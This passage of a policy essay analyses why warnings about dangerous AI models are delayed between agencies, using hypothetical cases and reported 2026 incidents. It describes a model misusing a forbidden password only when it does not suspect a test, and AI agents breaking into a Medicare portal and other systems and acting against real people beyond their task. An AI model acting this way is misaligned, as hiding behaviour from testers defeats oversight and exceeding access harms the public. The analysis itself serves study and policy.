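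On 8 November the Associated Press reported a more important change. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director and had still not resumed publishing five months after the supposed pause began, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). In August, Congress had started asking why. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received.

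The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. Critics feared officials would alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a closer connection with the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

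A finding that goes straight to the White House does not have to pass through a department whose main concern is helping American companies, and may reach the president sooner. But an informal arrangement may also leave no dated record of who knew about a dangerous model. That would suit anyone who wants to avoid blame, as a phone call would have suited the port manager. The reports do not say whether anyone chose the arrangement for this purpose, or whether the staff still send the commerce secretary a written copy of their results.

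## The mechanisms applied to three kinds of AI warning

No published account of the American dispute follows a test result from the people who found it to the people who needed it, so the three warnings below are hypothetical, though each is close to something that happened in 2026. For each warning, a mechanism ranks high if it is likely to delay, weaken or stop it. The rankings are judgments drawn from the older cases, so each comes with an observation that would prove it wrong.

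### A secret test result that water companies need

Suppose a signals-intelligence agency, one that intercepts foreign communications, runs a new AI model against 40 well-defended networks in a classified test. The model gets into 31 of them and also finds an unknown flaw in the controllers that water companies use to open and close valves. The civilian regulators of water and power need to know, but few of their staff have security clearances.

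The first half of this resembles a real event. On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos, the Anthropic model, had got into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the Pentagon's Cyber Command. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that this was an internal exercise, in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks. The NSA has not said what it found.

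A water regulator could have done very little with Warner's sentence. It is unclear which systems he meant. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* assigns them to the NSA. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* refers in its text only to nearly every system that testers tried the model on, without saying how many they tried. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that nobody should take the remark literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Warner was also arguing for compulsory testing before release, so a sceptical listener could hear the warning as part of a policy demand.

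Classification probably ranks first. The agency has good reason to hide how it runs its tests and which of its networks failed, since an enemy would start with those networks. Secrecy would hold back the details that make a result useful. It can't have held back the bare result in Warner's case, because a senator repeated it at a hearing. The government's process for reviewing models has the same problem, since many of its details remained confidential in August, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026).

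Even so, the agency could send a warning that reveals nothing secret, such as "take these controllers off the internet by Friday". Mission essence, the second-ranked mechanism, may explain why it wouldn't. Like the NSA, the agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, since foreign water companies may use the same controllers.

Blame comes third, because reporting that a model broke into the agency's own networks means admitting that the agency protected them badly. Source credibility is fourth. The regulators would probably consider the agency expert at hacking, but they couldn't check a conclusion sent without evidence. The agency may want the credit for telling the president first, though this should delay the warning by days rather than months. Jurisdiction is last, since a water regulator can't run such tests and doesn't threaten the agency's territory. It would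 rank much higher if the receiver were a rival testing centre.

An investigator could check this ranking by comparing flaws that are useful for spying with flaws that are not. If the agency withholds the useful flaws but reports the others within days, even though both carry the same classification, mission essence should rank first. Classification should also rank lower if even the regulators' few cleared staff never saw the full file.

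A regulator might believe such a warning and accept it as its own task, but stay silent because it lacks the staff to respond. Five days after the hearing, Warner's office complained in *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026) that the cuts at CISA had fallen mostly on senior career officials.

### A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test

In the second hypothetical case, a civilian testing unit with 30 staff gives a model 200 office tasks. In each task, the model comes across a password that it has no permission to use. The testers can read the model's written reasoning, and in 100 of the tasks the model mentions there that the task may be a test. It never uses the password in those tasks, but uses it six times in the other 100. The unit writes to the defence ministry, which already uses the same model to plan vehicle maintenance.

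If suspicion made no difference, the chance that all six cases would fall in the second group is about 1.4%, so luck is a poor explanation. The ministry could more plausibly object that the type of task explains the difference, rather than suspicion. The model may remark on tests mainly when a task is short and artificial, and it may have less need for a password in a short task. The unit could address this objection by writing every task in two versions that differ only in signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company name.

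A model might still recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the wider difficulty in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. Its pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

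This trend makes the unit's worry more serious, but it also gives the ministry a reason to doubt any particular piece of evidence. The unit can treat good behaviour in a test as possible concealment while the ministry treats it as a sign of safety, and another test of the same sort won't settle their disagreement.

The ministry's own records might show whether the model misuses its access. Misuse should appear there because the model has least reason to suspect a test when it is doing real work. If the model misused its access in 6% of comparable tasks, a random check of 50 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The ministry can run this check without telling the unit anything secret. A clean result would be a fair reason to give the warning less weight, if the people checking could recognise misuse.

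Source credibility ranks first here because the evidence is disputable and the sender is small and civilian. An officer who doubts a warning could also cite the tester's mistakes. AISI reported in August that, during one of its hacking tests, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls. But the incident concerns how safely AISI runs tests, not how well it interprets the results, and publishing its own failure is some evidence of honesty. Familiarity also helps AISI's credibility with British ministries, since the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies already work closely with it, according to a UK government factsheet.

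The second mechanism is blame. Officials at the ministry chose the model and built their work around it, so accepting the warning means admitting a mistake and losing a tool. But they can't safely ignore the warning either, because the letter is on file. Their easiest response is to ask for more research and keep using the model in the meantime.

Classification ranks third. Unusually, the secrets belong to the ministry being warned. It can't tell the unit everything it uses the model for, so the unit can't say whether its finding matters to the ministry's work. Jurisdiction is fourth because a unit that can only advise poses little threat, though it would rank higher if the unit could block purchases. Mission essence is fifth because armed forces routinely test whether their equipment works. Credit is last.

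A superior's order could stop such a warning before it reached another agency. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from the summer of 2026, Gold writes that when officials told CAISI to stop communicating with the public, they also barred it from meeting with other agencies. The Wall Street Journal, however, reported that the centre would keep working with other agencies. If CNN's sources were right, the ministry's opinion of the unit would hardly have mattered.

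The ministry's own laboratory could test the ranking by repeating the experiment. If it finds the same pattern and the ministry then restricts the model, doubt about the source was probably the main obstacle. If it finds the same pattern and the ministry carries on as before, either blame should rank first or the ministry needs the model too much to give it up.

### A company's report that its agents entered other people's systems

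An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In the third hypothetical case, a company tells a pensions agency that during training the company's AI agents got into the agency's statistics server and six other systems. One of those six belongs to a tax office and another to a public hospital, so the pensions agency now holds a warning that other public bodies need.

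Australia went through a similar episode. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. The date the Australian Signals Directorate heard about the breach comes from the Guardian, as cited in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents.

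| Period in 2026 (Australian time) | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody, though OpenAI held the records |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | OpenAI and, once it read the email, Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 15 to about 19 September | 4 | Those two and the Australian Signals Directorate |

OpenAI was therefore responsible for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator knew about the break-in. It seems not to have noticed the break-in for the first 54 days. It found it while reviewing billions of runs after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then waited at least 29 days before reporting it to an inbox meant for tips from the public.

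OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and accepts that the company should have handled its response better. Fear of blame is an obvious alternative explanation. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had also failed to disclose an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Outsiders cannot tell from the month's delay which explanation is right.

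The other nine days passed inside the government. Nobody at Services Australia read the email for almost 36 hours, because staff checked the inbox once a day. A weekend followed, and the security team then spent two days confirming the flaw. Earlier in the year, the Department of Home Affairs had told agencies how to prepare for AI that shortens attacks from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. An audit that Information Age covered in 2024 had rated Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents as "partly effective".

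Five of the nine days therefore passed within a single agency. Friction between agencies could have caused delay mainly in the last four, and the published timeline shows no sign of a dispute. Services Australia was also slow to follow up on OpenAI's email, which had offered a briefing. It did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

Mission essence fits what happened better than rivalry does. The security team treated the email as a report of a security flaw in a server, which is its normal work, and checked and fixed the flaw. But the email also reported something more unusual, that a company's agent had broken in without anyone telling it to. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body most obviously concerned with that, was among the last to hear.

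The official review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, came to a compatible conclusion. It called OpenAI's timing and method of disclosure inadequate and found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents like this one. Because officials were unsure how novel the case was, nobody considered its wider implications early.

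They had some help with that question. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a notice about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face on 24 July, nearly seven weeks before the email arrived. The department ran its review with Services Australia and the directorate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Both agencies had an interest in a verdict that mostly blamed the company. The timeline supports that verdict anyway, and the review did call for better sharing between agencies.

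In the hypothetical case, mission essence ranks first, because the pensions agency will fix its own server and may never think of the hospital. Blame ranks second, because telling the tax office about the agents means admitting that they got into the pensions server too. But the company could publish its message at any time, which makes silence risky. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

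Source credibility ranks third because the agency will reasonably want to check an unexpected email before alarming anyone else, and checking takes days. Jurisdiction is fourth and would matter more if two agencies wanted to lead the response. Classification is fifth because the message arrives unclassified, though a signals agency might restrict it later. Credit is last because an agency gets little praise for having been broken into.

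Dated emails would show whether this is right. If the agency told the tax office and the hospital on the first day and delayed only the part about its own server, fear of blame should rank first. If it told them nothing until it had checked every claim, doubt about the source was the larger obstacle.

The company can also leave out information that other agencies need. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agent might have compromised three other government systems. The part of the email that Bot Mutiny describes concerns only the Medicare portal. If a company tells each agency only about that agency's system, no agency can see that the incidents are connected.

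In November Australia's government accepted a recommendation to consider requiring AI incidents to be reported within a time limit. A limit that started on the day of discovery would have covered 29 of OpenAI's 83 days. It might also discourage companies from searching old records, because the deadline would apply only to incidents they found.

| Mechanism | Secret hacking test | Behaviour under test | Company's report |
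|---|---|---|---|
| Mission essence | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Jurisdiction | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Credit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Blame | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Classification | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Source credibility | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Jurisdiction was the main issue in the American dispute of 2026, but it ranks no higher than fourth for any of the three kinds of warning. The dispute was over which agency would do the testing, and an agency can fight hard for that role without having any particular reason to hide a finished result from a hospital. Blame ranks near the top for all three because each finding reflects badly on an agency that has to pass it on or act on it.

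### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A receiver may also hear that another part of the government distrusts the source. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Gold, the company had refused to remove limits that prevented the military from using its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. That summer, a federal court ruled that the label should be removed, while a related case continued.

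There is little sign that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon lowered its credibility with other officials. When Anthropic said in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release, the administration did not dismiss the claim as coming from an untrustworthy supplier. The White House worked closely with the company even while the two sides were in court. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos by the end of April. Trump later told Axios that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat.

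But an agency that uses Anthropic's model doesn't necessarily believe the company's warnings. It could distrust everything Anthropic says and still want the best hacking tool available. The quarrel was also about terms of use, so it gave agencies little reason to doubt what the company knew about its own models. A dispute over falsified test results would give them more reason, and that distrust might well spread.

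Officials did reject Anthropic's word once. In June the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and its public version, Fable, over ways around their safeguards, although Anthropic called the action overblown and technically unfounded. The department probably discounted the objection because the company was defending its own product, and it might have treated any developer the same way, though the label could also explain the decision.

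A label could also block a warning without changing anyone's opinion of the source. An official who believes the rules forbid contact with a listed company may leave its letter unopened, even if he thinks its engineers are excellent. Evidence of lost credibility, by contrast, might be a note in which an energy regulator gives the Pentagon's label as its reason for doubting an Anthropic finding, after accepting a similar one from OpenAI.

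### What differs from the older cases

In the older cases a public body usually saw the danger first. The agriculture ministry's own laboratory identified BSE, and the CIA knew about Mihdhar's visa. With AI the developer often knows first. The Australian review says that developers have the best view of their models' abilities and behaviour. The developer then has to warn an agency before agencies can warn each other, and rivalry between agencies has no direct effect on that first step.

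Rivalry may affect warnings indirectly, because a company can choose which agency to tell. In June Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's models to the Treasury, although Commerce had the testing centre. A company might prefer whichever agency asks the fewest questions or keeps secrets best. An agency that relies on what companies tell it in confidence may hesitate to share it with a rival, in case they go elsewhere next time. Intelligence services have a similar concern about their informants, though a company may also have lawyers, investors and a product to sell.

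The agencies are also customers. A defence ministry that plans maintenance with a model loses something if the model turns out to be unsafe, whereas the FAA had to promote the airlines but did not need them to do its own work. Being a customer also gives an agency evidence about a model, and the NSA apparently learned what Mythos could do by using it. The agency with the best evidence that a model is dangerous may therefore also have the most to lose by accepting that evidence.

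The most hopeful difference is that other people can repeat many AI tests. A second laboratory can give the same model the same tasks, whereas nobody could rerun the Japanese fleet's radio silence and Israel had no second source like Marwan. But the laboratory needs access to the model, which it can lose for political reasons. AISI and other allied users lost access to Mythos when the Commerce Department restricted it in June, according to Straight Arrow, although the company and the government later resolved the dispute. Some tests are also hard for outsiders to repeat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that only the government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

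Two honest laboratories may get different results from the same model. If it breaks into 30 of 50 practice networks in the first laboratory and 24 of 50 in the second, the gap may be due to chance. Even if the model's ability were the same in both, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four. The laboratories can run more trials, unlike the port manager, who could not repeat a fire.

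Repeated tests also make it easier to find out whether a ministry's response depends on who sends the warning. A ministry might receive the same result from a civilian unit and from its own laboratory, each using the same tasks and providing full records. If it acted only on its own laboratory's report, it could not claim that the civilian unit's evidence was weaker.
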